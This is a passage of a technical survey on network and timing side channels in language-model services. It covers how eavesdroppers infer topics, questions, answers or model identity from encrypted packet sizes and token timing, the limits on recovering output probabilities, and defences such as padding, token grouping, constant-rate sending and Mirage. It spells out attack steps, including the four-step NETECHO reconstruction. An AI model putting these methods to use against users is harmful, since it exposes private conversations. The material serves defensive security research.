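With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, *Whisper Leak* projects 100% precision for 17 of the 28 models at thresholds that caught 5 to 20% of the targets, but for only eight models at a threshold that caught half of them.

The projection depends on very few false alarms. For four models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to catch half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations would produce the 10.5%. Each test probably included about that many, since 2,340 is about a fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions.

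If none of 2,340 conversations triggers an alarm, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be as high as 0.13%. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would cause 13 false alarms. If there were one target conversation among them, a classifier that catches a fifth of targets would raise an average of 0.2 correct alarms, so its precision would be about 1.5%. The test therefore can't show whether the classifier's alarms would be almost always right or almost always wrong.

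The researchers advise reading these projections cautiously for similar reasons. They also note that a real observer might do better than they did. When they collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, their classifiers kept improving as the training data grew.

### From topics to whole conversations

Zhang and colleagues went further and tried to reconstruct both the question and the answer. Their method has four steps:

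1. The observer uses the service as an ordinary customer and stores thousands of conversations with their traces.
2. A program finds the stored conversations whose traces are most like the victim's.
3. A language model on the observer's computer uses these as examples to write a similar answer, but it may choose only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's trace.
4. A second model guesses the question. The observer sends several guesses to the service, keeps the one whose trace fits best, and repeats the process up to three times.

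On average, the attack succeeded for about 95% of conversations, where Zhang and colleagues defined success as a reconstruction at least 50% similar to the original. They measured similarity by characters, words and meaning. The 50% threshold was easy to reach, because even before any reconstruction, the stored conversations from step 2 were 69% similar to the victim's in the medical set and 52% in the legal set, averaged over the three measures.

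The character measure better shows what the trace contributed. For medical answers, similarity was 0.32 for the stored examples, 0.47 with the GPT-4o API, where the observer saw the combined length of two tokens, and 0.85 on the website built on GPT-4o, where the observer saw each token's length. The same model's answers were much easier to reconstruct when the software sent them in smaller pieces.

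All six set-ups except the DeepSeek website had some defence, such as sending several tokens together. The researchers added padding themselves in the two set-ups that used vLLM. They did not attack the official websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which combined padding with larger groups of tokens. The high success rates therefore apply to APIs and to websites that other developers build on them.

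### Why the studies disagree about timing

The value of timing depends partly on what the observer wants to know. Pouryousef and colleagues tested this by using the same recordings of 60,000 conversations for two tasks. They sorted their measurements into families and trained a separate classifier on each family. The two tasks use somewhat different sets of measurements, and the prompt test excludes the user's request because its size would reveal the prompt's length.

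| Measurements | Which of ten models? | Which of six kinds of prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 16.7% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 49.1% |
| Bursts | 94.2% | not tested separately |
| All | 95.7% | 67.4% |

A burst is a run of packets travelling in the same direction, and burst measurements combine sizes with timing. Sizes were much better than timing for identifying the model, but slightly worse for identifying the kind of prompt. Removing timing from the full set of measurements made no difference to identifying the model, but lowered the score for identifying the kind of prompt by 7.3 percentage points.

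Packet sizes may identify a model for reasons unrelated to the text it writes. The size of the smallest burst in a response hardly varied within each model but took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this could reflect fixed messages from the serving software. Such a message would almost be enough to identify the model, while timing varies with every answer.

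They found a similar gap with teams of AI agents that worked together on one of ten kinds of task. A classifier recognised the task 54 to 59% of the time without measurements of packet sizes or data volume, depending on how the agents were organised, and about 85% of the time with them.

Temperature also matters for some tasks and not others. It greatly affected how well exact medical questions could be recognized, but *Whisper Leak* found no statistically significant effect from varying GPT-4o's temperature. Its classifier was trained on many wordings of one topic, so it does not depend on two answers being nearly identical.

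The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of signal. In the EAGLE test, the random forest identified 77.6% of questions from packet sizes at the lowest temperature, while the Gaussian mixtures that Carlini and Nasr favoured identified only 27.2% from the same data. From arrival times, they identified 14.4% and 2.6% respectively. A weak result for timing may therefore be due as much to the classifier as to the signal.

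The network path affects packet timing far more than packet sizes. Pouryousef and colleagues describe their subject as cloud services, but they recorded packets that had not yet crossed the internet. Their 66.5% for timing is therefore probably higher than an observer further along the route could achieve.

Timing reveals the pace of decoding only if the server sends packets as the model completes each step. If the server waits until it has two tokens, or fifty, the gaps between packets no longer match those steps. This may be why Zhang and colleagues learned nothing from GPT-4o's token counts, although Soleimani and colleagues had earlier used signs of server optimisations to attack ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had changed how it streams text or deliberately restructured its packets, but the lengths of the tokens still revealed the topic.

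## Can an observer work back from timing to the output distribution?

The attacks described so far recovered a topic, a question, the name of a model or the words of an answer. None used timing to recover the probabilities from which the model drew those words. Recovering them would be much harder because each measurement reduces a whole distribution to a single number, such as a count of steps or tokens.

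### Text, distribution and prompt

Suppose a user asks whether a rash is serious. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4, and then draws "no". An observer who recovers the distribution learns that "yes" was more likely, but not that the user read "no". Recovering the text instead would reveal the "no" without the probabilities. Neither observer learns the prompt, since many other questions could produce the same word and probabilities.

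As with the cache attacks, an observer who has the prompt, the answer and a copy of the model can compute the probabilities directly, so timing helps only an observer who lacks at least one of these.

### What each measurement depends on

The table lists the main quantities that vary with the probabilities. The last column shows what an observer would still not know after measuring each quantity perfectly.

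| Quantity | What it depends on | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the plain loop | Stop-token probabilities along the path taken | Probabilities of all the other tokens |
| Extra steps in beam search | The open hypothesis's lead in score and how fast it shrinks | The lead and the rate separately |
| Iterations of the old top-p loop | Size of the nucleus | Which tokens it holds and how probable each is |
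| Draws in top-k rejection sampling | Combined probability of the allowed tokens | How they share that probability |
| Tokens per pass in speculative decoding | Agreement between the draft and the large model | Whether the large model was certain |
| Draws until answers agree | How concentrated the answers are | Which answer is ahead |
| Rounds in a diffusion model with a confidence threshold | Information in the text, which sets a minimum | Whether a slow text was really improbable |

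Chance also affects most of these quantities. The exception is the size of the nucleus, which the probabilities determine exactly, so it is the best case for an observer trying to work back to the output distribution.

### Different distributions, same measurement

Even the best case fails. Take a vocabulary of five tokens and a top-p threshold of 0.9, and compare two distributions:

- A gives the tokens probabilities of 0.89, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01.
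- B gives them probabilities of 0.46, 0.45, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02.

The nucleus holds two tokens in both cases, since the top two add up to 0.94 in A and 0.91 in B. But A has a clear favourite and an entropy of 0.48, while B is almost evenly split between its top two tokens and has an entropy of 1.03. The observer can conclude from a nucleus of two only that the most probable token has a probability between 0.45 and 0.9.

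The observer also can't tell which token is most likely. If "yes" and "no" swap probabilities, the size of the nucleus stays the same, as does any other measurement that depends only on the shape of the distribution.

GPT-2 has 50,257 probabilities at each step instead of five, but they do not vary independently. As *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains, a language model first computes a much shorter list of hidden numbers and then multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the scores. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 hidden numbers, which is still far too many to determine from one measurement, and they change with each token.

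Speculative decoding has the same problem. In some systems, the draft model proposes a tree of alternative continuations instead of a single sequence. *Speculative Sampling via Exponential Races* (2025) points out that several different acceptance distributions can lead to the same best tree, with the same acceptance probability for every guess in it.

Some systems also replace the usual acceptance rule with a looser one that doesn't preserve the large model's distribution exactly. According to *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026), methods such as Medusa keep a guessed token *y* if

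$$p(y)>\min\big(\epsilon,\ \delta e^{-H(p)}\big),$$

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the large model's distribution and the operator chooses *ε* and *δ*. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.3. A token with a probability of 0.99 easily passes the threshold of 0.1. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the threshold drops to 0.0003, and each of them passes with a probability of 0.001. A draft that always proposes one of the large model's top tokens would therefore run at full speed whether the large model was nearly certain or had no idea.

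### How much information a measurement can carry

In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) prove that, whatever the observer wants to know, an observation with *k* possible values leaks at most $\log_2 k$ bits, and a leak of *b* bits multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most $2^b$.

When speculative decoding drafts four tokens per pass, each pass yields between one and five tokens, so the count leaks at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits. Seeing one count could raise an observer's chance of guessing the user's question from one in 1,000 to at most five in 1,000.

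A series of *n* passes has at most $5^n$ possible sequences of counts, so the limit grows to about 2.3*n* bits, or 232 bits for 100 passes. Storing GPT-2's 768 hidden numbers for one step takes about 12,300 bits at the usual 16 bits each. Picking one question from a list of 50 takes only 5.6 bits, which three passes could in principle supply. The counts could therefore carry more than enough information to recognise a known text, but only a small fraction of what reconstructing an unknown distribution would take.

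This calculation covers only the token counts. Exact arrival times can take many more values, so the limit for them depends on how finely the observer can distinguish durations.

The actual leak is often below the limit, because some values are more common than others. Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi (2019) give a small example in *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels*. A program has a secret number from 1 to 7. It runs for 1 second if the secret is 1, for 5 seconds if it is between 2 and 5, and for 10 seconds if it is 6 or 7. Secrets with the same running time form a class, and no amount of timing can separate the members of a class. If there are $B_i$ secrets in class *i* and *B* in total, all equally likely, the average leak is

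$$\log_2 B-\frac{1}{B}\sum_i B_i\log_2 B_i .$$

Here the classes have one, four and two members, so the leak is 2.81 − 1.43 = 1.38 bits, a little below the limit of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

The amount leaked varies between secrets around that average. An observer learns a secret of 1 exactly but cannot tell a secret of 3 from three others. Issa and colleagues use an example from earlier work to show how an average can mislead. One system leaks an 80-bit secret in full one time in eight and otherwise leaks almost nothing, while a second always leaks the first 11 bits. The first leaks slightly less on average, about 10 bits rather than 11, but an observer can guess the whole secret at least one time in eight in the first system and practically never in the second. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) found a significant gap of this kind in the timing of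 real software for RSA, a widely used encryption method.

The same could happen with language models, since a few answers may have very distinctive timing while most do not. Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that gaps between packets supply an average of 1.68 bits about a model's identity, but some models may be much easier to recognise than this average suggests.

Researchers have measured leaks of this kind in ordinary software. In *Efficient Detection and Quantification of Timing Leaks with Neural Networks*, Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict a program's running time from its secret and public inputs, then counted how many secrets fell into each timing class. They measured a leak of 3.0 bits in a Java application called SnapBuddy. No one seems to have published a similar figure for how much a decoder's timing reveals about its token probabilities.

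### Matching instead of inverting

Inversion uses a measurement to calculate the probabilities that caused it. It can work when there are few unknowns. For example, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* fits a formula for response time to models whose design is public. It then estimates the hidden model's width by another method and puts it into the formula, which leaves the number of layers as the only unknown to solve for. A customer can time as many requests as the calculation needs.

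Matching starts from a list of candidates instead. The observer works out what trace each candidate would produce, by running the same model or sending the candidate to the same service, and picks the one whose trace is closest to the observed trace. Sun and colleagues used this method to recognise forum posts from nucleus sizes, and nearly all the network attacks do something similar. Shukla and colleagues used matching to infer what an image showed, after training on the running times of similar labelled images. The running time varied because of a step in the middle of the network that compares values to find the largest, so the attack did not involve the output probabilities.

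Matching works only if repeated traces of one candidate resemble each other more than they resemble traces of other candidates. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested this by recording the tokens per round twice for each of 50 medical questions, at a temperature of 0.3. On a scale where 1 means two traces have the same shape, traces of the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, and those of different questions scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The gap between the ranges is narrow and could close with thousands of questions instead of 50.

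In *NETECHO*, Zhang and colleagues call the step from conversation to trace a "lossy projection", because different conversations can produce identical traces. To reconstruct a conversation anyway, they assume that conversations with similar traces also have similar meanings. The trace only narrows the possibilities, so the observer's language model fills in much of the reconstructed text with what is typical of medical or legal conversations.

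An observer who uses timing to pick the right prompt and answer from a list of candidates can then compute all the probabilities by running a copy of the model on that text. The timing supplies only the few bits needed to choose the candidate. This method does not give the observer the distribution if the right text is not on the list or the model is secret.

### How many measurements does it take?

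Noise limits both methods. Suppose an observer wants to distinguish two possible mean times that are *d* apart, and each measurement has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of *s*. The best rule is to average *n* measurements and see which mean is closer. The average has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt n$, and the rule fails when the noise pushes it more than *d*/2 in the wrong direction. For this to happen only 5% of the time, *d*/2 must equal 1.645 standard deviations of the average, which gives

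$$n=(2\times 1.645)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2\approx 10.8\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 .$$

| Difference in mean time (*d*) | Noise (*s*) | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 10 ms | 5 |
| 1 ms | 10 ms | about 1,080 |
| 0.5 ms | 5 ms | about 1,080 |
| 10 microseconds | 5 ms | about 2.7 million |

The first row corresponds to the gap between predictable and less predictable text in the earlier speculative decoding example. The third is about the size of the delay when Qrita's rough cut fails. The last is roughly the difference a sampler might cause by doing slightly more work. At 20 ms per token, collecting 2.7 million observations would take 15 hours of continuous text generation.

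Even this is optimistic, because real delays are not independent. If every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.01, the noise in the average cannot fall below a tenth of *s*, however many measurements the observer takes. If *s* is 10 ms, the noise is at least 1 ms, which is too much to detect a 1 ms difference reliably. Spreading the measurements over several days would help, as long as the service did not change in the meantime.

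An observer on the same machine faces less noise but may still be unable to measure a single step. On one workstation, Song and colleagues could tell when a model was generating text, but generation changed each measurement too little for them to count the tokens.

### Variation that comes from sampling

A perfect clock would not remove the randomness of decoding itself. Even at a constant acceptance rate, the number of tokens per pass varies. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models it with a truncated geometric distribution, which gives these percentages for four guesses:

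| Acceptance rate | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 41% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 10% | 24% |

If both rates are equally likely beforehand, one pass gives the observer an average of 0.026 bits about which is correct, far below the limit of 2.3. Nearly all of the variation in the count is chance. By the formula above, the observer would need about 80 passes (roughly 250 tokens) to tell the two rates apart with 5% error. The result would be an average over those 250 or so positions, each with its own distribution.

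To learn about one particular distribution, the observer has to measure the same step repeatedly. A customer can do this by sending the same prompt many times and asking for a single token, but the customer also sees which tokens come back. Over the 1,080 requests needed to detect a 1 ms timing difference, the customer could estimate a token probability of 0.3 to within about three percentage points just by counting how often the token appeared. Timing is therefore a poor way for customers to learn probabilities, unless the provider hides the tokens.

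An eavesdropper can't see the tokens and usually can't repeat the request. Even if the user asks the same question again, random sampling will probably produce a different text. The fortieth token in each answer then comes from a different distribution, so averaging their timings mixes data from two unknown distributions.

Some secrets stay fixed while the public inputs change, such as the hidden instructions an application adds to every question. Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and Trivedi analyse observers who see the running time for one secret with many different public inputs. In their example, the secret is a number from 1 to 1,023, and the time depends on how many ones it has in binary. Repeated measurements remove noise, so the observer eventually learns the exact number of ones. But they can't distinguish secrets that always take the same time, so on average 7.3 of the original 10 bits remain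 unknown.

### Estimating confidence from pace

An observer might estimate only a summary of the distribution, such as its entropy. In *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, Pankratov and Alistarh (2025) prove a limit on speculative decoding that relates its speed to entropy. They consider an ideal draft program that takes no time to run and has access to the large model's exact probabilities. Its best strategy is to propose the most probable continuations, up to the number of positions the large model can check at once.

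Suppose the draft can propose 30 guesses per pass. If two tokens are equally likely at every step, 30 guesses cover every continuation up to four tokens long (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so each pass yields five tokens, four guessed and one extra. If five tokens are equally likely instead, 30 guesses cover continuations only up to two tokens long (5 + 25), so each pass yields three tokens. An observer who saw an average of four tokens per pass could rule out the second case. An average of three would fit both, because a real draft program makes mistakes, which might lower the first case's average to three.

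In general, if the large model can check *P* positions at once, the expected number of tokens per pass satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[X]\le\frac{\mu+\mu_{(2)}}{\mu^2}\ln P+O(1),$$

where *μ* is the average entropy, $\mu_{(2)}$ is the average of $(\ln p)^2$ over the tokens the model might draw, and *O*(1) stands for a term that does not grow with *P*. An observer who knew *P* and the average pace would still have two unknowns in one inequality. The proof also treats the distributions at different steps as independent, which Pankratov and Alistarh admit is unreasonable for language. Their tests on Llama models nevertheless found that the limit tracked the actual performance of EAGLE-3, a recent version of EAGLE.

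An observer can learn more about the draft from a slow pace. *AdaEDL* (2024) estimates that the acceptance rate is at least about $1-\sqrt{\gamma H}$, where *H* is the entropy of the draft's distribution and *γ* is a constant, so a low acceptance rate suggests that the draft was uncertain.

Individual rounds roughly show where a text becomes unpredictable. Zhou and colleagues found that the large model's entropy was lower, on average, at accepted guesses than at the rejected guess that ended the round. However, they recorded the entropy directly from the model instead of inferring it from timing.

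The closest published attacks on confidence itself involve early-exit networks, which stop partway through their layers once they are confident enough. The main experiments in *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) use a threshold of 0.9, so an observer who can tell where such a network stopped learns whether its confidence had passed 0.9 by that point. *GATEBLEED* (2025) detects whether a network stopped early by timing a processor's built-in matrix accelerator, even when stopping early saves almost no time overall. The attack uses this to infer whether an example was in the training data, with near-perfect results on a small image network and a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It works without access to any probabilities, but each exit reveals only whether confidence passed the threshold.

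No published work seems to have reconstructed a language model's output distribution from timing. Researchers have recovered scores, but from much richer signals than timing. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) extracts them from a small device by targeting the step that turns scores into probabilities. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) recovers numerical values from the tokens returned by an API that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reconstructs scores from the few probabilities an API reveals, and its analysis explicitly assumes that the attacker learns nothing from timing.

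## Which defences hide the timing, and what do they cost?

An observer of encrypted traffic can measure how fast tokens arrive, the size of each packet and the total length of the answer. Most defences hide only one of the three. For example, the fixed-length sampling loop described earlier stops another program on the same machine from counting iterations, but does not change the pace of speculative decoding.

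### Sending tokens at a steady pace

Carlini and Nasr propose a constant output rate, with the server sending one message at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and holds back the rest. As long as the empty messages look the same as the real ones, an observer sees messages arrive at the same intervals for every text.

Carlini and Nasr used the gaps between packets in GPT-4o's answers in several languages to estimate how much delay and traffic would be added by sending messages at fixed intervals. With a message every 10 ms, users would notice almost no delay, but traffic would grow by 50 to 300%. With one every 80 ms, at least 90% of messages would carry a real token and traffic would grow by less than 10%, but each token would arrive 4 to 13 ms later. They consider this overhead acceptable because the gaps between tokens vary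 much less than the timing of ordinary web traffic. They conclude that the defence would stop their attacks completely. This follows from its design, but they did not repeat the attacks against it.

These defences add more overhead when speculative decoding makes some texts much faster than others. In the earlier example, predictable text took 15 ms per token and less predictable text took 31 ms. If the server sends a message every 15 ms, the less predictable text fills only about half of the messages, and dummy messages can fill the rest. However, a 200-token answer still ends after 3 seconds if the text is predictable and after 6.2 seconds if it is less predictable. To hide that difference as well, the server must send both texts at about 31 ms per token. The predictable text then takes about twice as long, and its speed-up over plain decoding falls from 3.4 times to 1.6 times.

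The real interval would have to be slightly longer, because each round yields from one to five tokens and the server needs a small reserve of tokens to cover rounds that yield few.

The delay affects the provider less than the user. The model still generates the text at full speed, and the processor can move on to other requests while finished tokens wait to be sent. A person reading the answer would hardly notice the delay, since 31 ms per token is about 32 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. It matters more to a program that needs the whole answer before it can continue, such as a coding agent.

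### Other ways to hide the pace

Switching off speculative decoding removes the cause of the difference in pace. In the example, every token would then take 50 ms. Users would wait longer than with the steady stream, and the large model would run more forward passes, which would raise the provider's costs. The loss is smaller on a busy server, but the steadier pace may make token counts easier to recover.

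Random delays are easy to add but offer little protection, because an observer can average them out. Suppose the server pauses for a random time of up to 100 ms after each token. The pauses average 50 ms, with a standard deviation of about 29 ms, and they make both texts arrive more slowly than they would without speculative decoding. If the pauses were the only noise, the formula in the previous section shows that an observer would need only about 35 gaps to tell the two texts apart with 95% accuracy.

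A server can also send the whole answer at once. This hides the gaps between tokens and the size of each token, but even at 15 ms per token, the user would wait 7.5 seconds to see any of a 500-token answer. An observer can still see the total time and total size, which the attack on translations used, and could divide the time by the size to estimate the average pace.

*Whisper Leak* describes NetShaper, a more flexible system built for ordinary network traffic. It sits between the server and the network and adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals. It guarantees a mathematical limit on what any observer can learn, which the operator can tighten by accepting more delay and traffic. The researchers did not test it on language models.

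### Padding packets and grouping tokens

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* tested defences against its own attack, in which an observer uses packet sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a user asked. The strongest defence padded the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes. The attack's accuracy fell to 2%, the level expected by chance, but the payload grew 230-fold.

That figure overstates the extra traffic because it counts only the bytes of the tokens. The average payload was between four and five bytes. If each packet also carried 264 bytes of other data, as each token did in DeepSeek's API, the packets would become about five times as large. The researchers chose 1,024 bytes to allow for systems that produce up to 128 tokens per round, so a system limited to five tokens per round could use much smaller packets. With either packet size, observers can still see when packets arrive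 and how many there are.

Two defences with lower overhead worked less well. One adds up to 48 random bytes to each packet. The other collects the tokens from 20 rounds and sends them together. The table gives the observer's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 for three of the systems described earlier. The padding tests used 20 training recordings per question, and the other tests used 30.

| System | No defence | Random padding | Groups of 20 rounds |
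|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 27% | 52% |
| LADE | 65% | close to 2% | 9.2% |
| BiLD | 49.2% | close to 2% | 11.2% |

REST was the hardest to protect because its pattern barely changes between runs. Even the totals for 20 rounds were distinctive enough to identify half the questions.

Random padding made the payload five to eight times as large. Grouping adds no data, but at 60 ms per round the user would see new text only every 1.2 seconds.

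The researchers also suggest, but did not test, spreading the tokens from each round over the time until the next round. Four tokens from a 60 ms round would go out 15 ms apart instead of in a burst. An observer could still count them, so the server would have to limit the number sent per round and carry the rest over, which makes this defence similar to a steady stream.

### How far the scores fall against a trained classifier

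*Whisper Leak* tested similar defences against its classifiers for money-laundering questions, using both sizes and timing.

| Defence | Service | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected fake packets | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The researchers measured random padding on the live service and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. They highlighted GPT-4o mini because it was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk, but grouping did not protect Qwen2.5 Plus.

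Of the three defences, only injecting fake packets at random moments directly targets timing without delaying real tokens, so the researchers prefer it to a constant rate. The fake packets typically double or triple the traffic. Their effect on a classifier that used only timing was modest and uneven. The score fell from 83.6% to 75.9% for GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's servers and from 81.1% to 77.2% for Claude 3 Haiku, but barely changed for Gemini 1.5 Flash (82.2% to 81.7%) or Mistral Large (64.4% to 64.6%). Packet sizes also became less useful for classification on some services, and the score for Grok 3 mini fell from 90.0% to 72.1%.

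The researchers judge that random padding probably reduces the risk to a level that no longer matters in practice, even though the attack still scored 93% against it. Their projections partly support this. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers without the new padding. With one target among 10,000 other conversations, a classifier set to catch 10% of the targets would have been right in only 2.3% of its alarms. At a setting that caught 5%, however, the projected precision was 100%, because no false alarms happened to occur in the test. The protection therefore depends on the target being rare and on an observer being unable to build a better classifier.

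### Mirage: delaying the whole stream

Yan and Zhang's *Mirage*, from November 2026, also controls when tokens leave the server, but does so to protect the shared prompt cache. A cached opening speeds up the first token, so a customer can test guesses about how someone else's prompt continues by sending each one to the service and looking for a quick reply.

Mirage counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, the first one passes normally, and a second one soon afterwards triggers the defence. The server then chooses a target time to first token, $\tau$, near the slow end of the range for uncached prompts. If the first token is ready at time $t$, the delay is

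$$\Delta = \max(0,\ \tau - t).$$

The server delays every token in the answer by the same amount. If the first three tokens are ready after 150, 165 and 180 ms and the target for the first is 418 ms, the server delays each by 268 ms and sends them at 418, 433 and 448 ms. If it held back only the first token, the later ones would queue behind it and leave in a burst that revealed the delay.

Yan and Zhang tested the Mirage defence against three published attacks on three models. It cut one attack's success rate from 92.4% to 0.2% on a model with 14 billion parameters, and another's from 81.8% to zero on Llama 3 8B. They also tested a customer who knew how Mirage worked and measured every guess repeatedly. On an undefended server, this customer's score for telling cached from uncached prompts, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.81 with ten measurements to 0.96 with twenty. Mirage reduced the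 score with twenty measurements to 0.53.

Mirage mainly slows suspicious requests. Ordinary public prompts took a median of 55.2 ms to produce a first token, compared with 54.4 ms without the defence. Giving each customer a separate cache, the usual alternative, raised this time by about 45% on the largest model because the server had to process the same text again for different customers. With Mirage, customers still share a cache, and the processor can work on other requests during the delay.

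But the gaps in the example are still 15 ms, and a text with 31 ms gaps would keep them too, so Mirage does not hide the pace of decoding from a network observer. It does not hide the number of tokens either, and Yan and Zhang state that this is not one of its aims.

### Hiding the length

In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang and colleagues suggest three places to tackle differences in length: the prompt, the serving system and the tokenizer.

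The simplest option is to ask the model for a fixed length. Researchers changed "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation" in three classification tasks where the length had been especially revealing. For GPT-4o, the observer's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9%, with 50% expected by chance. For Gemma2-9B, it rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.3%. Developers therefore need to test the instruction on each model. If it fails, examples that work against the model's usual tendency may help, as they did in the earlier tests.

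For translation, the system could hold back each answer until the slowest language would have finished, and pad the text to the size of the longest language's. The delay depends on the tokenizer. In the Tower model, Korean needs about twice as many tokens as other languages, so the average translation would take 93% longer. For M2M100 and MBart50, the delay is only about 13%. Padding would add 67% to the size of the text for Tower and 108% for the other two, where the text also has to match the size of Hindi. These figures come from averages, and an individual answer that ran past the target would still stand out.

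A tokenizer that used the same number of bytes per token in every language would remove part of the signal at its source. But a model learns to use one tokenizer during training, so changing the tokenizer usually means retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much this would reduce quality.

A provider could also hide part of the length. Suppose a service that does not stream releases each answer only 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds after the request. By the bound in the previous section, the release time then reveals at most 2 bits about one answer. The delay at most doubles the wait for an answer that takes more than five seconds to generate.

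A streaming service could hide when an answer ends, without making the user wait, by sending dummy packets afterwards. An answer of 100 tokens at 31 ms each would finish after 3.1 seconds, and dummy packets would continue until, say, 31 seconds. This would use ten times the traffic, and a user who replied after ten seconds would reveal that the answer had already ended.

### What have companies deployed?

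Several companies changed their services after researchers warned them about packet sizes. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* announced the first of the changes below, and *Whisper Leak* lists those that followed in 2025.

| Company | Defence | Date | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random text in each message | March 2024 | Packet sizes |
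| OpenAI | Random text in each message | August 2025 | Packet sizes |
| xAI | Unspecified fix | August 2025 | Unclear |
| Mistral | Random text in each message | September 2025 | Packet sizes |
| Microsoft | Same method as OpenAI | October 2025 | Packet sizes |
| Anthropic and Google | Padding and grouping in chatbots, grouping in APIs | Observed by October 2025 | Packet sizes and some timing |

The evidence is strongest for Cloudflare and Microsoft, which describe their own services. Cloudflare adds a field called "p", containing a string of random length, both for the models it runs and for traffic that customers send through its gateway to other providers. Microsoft describes a similar field called "obfuscation" in its blog post on *Whisper Leak* and says it tested the field's effect directly. The entries for OpenAI, Mistral and xAI also rely on Microsoft's account.

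The main evidence about Anthropic's and Google's defences is an outside survey in *NETECHO*. Zhang and colleagues found that both companies' chatbot websites sent padded packets of several thousand bytes, as ChatGPT did, while their APIs only grouped tokens. *Whisper Leak* suggests that the two companies probably introduced grouping to send fewer messages, not to prevent attacks.

*NETECHO* describes OpenAI's API as unpadded, while *Whisper Leak* reports that OpenAI added padding in August 2025. *NETECHO* may use traffic recorded before that change.

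None of these accounts mentions a constant sending rate. They all date from 2025 or earlier, so the services may have changed their defences by late 2026. Adding random text to a message changes its size but not its arrival time. Carlini and Nasr reported in 2024 that their timing attack still worked after services had fixed the leak of token lengths.

Padding can weaken a timing attack that also relies on packet sizes, as the one on Claude 3 Opus did, but short padding might not be enough. The padding strings in Cloudflare's published example are 2 to 37 characters long, while each token added about 150 bytes to Claude's packets. Padding that short would obscure the number of letters in a token, but an observer could still tell whether a packet held one token or two.

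A provider's defences can also protect only part of the route to the user. Many websites get answers from a provider's API and send them on to their own users one token at a time. In *NETECHO*, Zhang and colleagues found that an observer near the user could then see the size of each token, even if the provider had padded or grouped the tokens.

### Why providers accept some leakage

The *Whisper Leak* researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025. Some declined to make changes, for reasons the researchers do not explain, and several never replied.

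Speed is the most obvious reason to leave some timing visible. Users want text to appear immediately, and sending tokens at a steady rate or in large groups would lose some of the speed that providers gained from speculative decoding. Extra bandwidth is probably a weaker reason, since *Whisper Leak* argues that providers usually care less about it than about delay or computing power.

Changing the format of messages can also break other people's software. *NETECHO* describes compatibility as often a bigger obstacle than the overhead of the change. Cloudflare's extra field required no changes by customers. Programs can ignore such a field, which makes it easier to introduce than a new way of delivering the text.

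Providers can also point to the practical limits of the attacks. Cloudflare reproduced the original attack on token lengths but found that its accuracy varied greatly across other prompts and models. An observer cannot check a reconstructed answer against the real one. Cloudflare had seen no malicious use of the attack, and iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the later attack outside research.

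The absence of known attacks is weak evidence, though. A network observer only listens to the user's traffic, so neither the user nor the provider would notice. The requests an observer sends to train its classifier would look like any other customer's. An internet provider or government could also record traffic now and analyse it later with a better classifier.

Microsoft's post on *Whisper Leak* advises worried users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, turn off streaming where they can, or use a VPN. A VPN keeps someone on the same wireless network from directly seeing the connection to the AI service, but it does not hide the variation in timing. The classifier that recognised commercial models still worked on traffic sent through a VPN.
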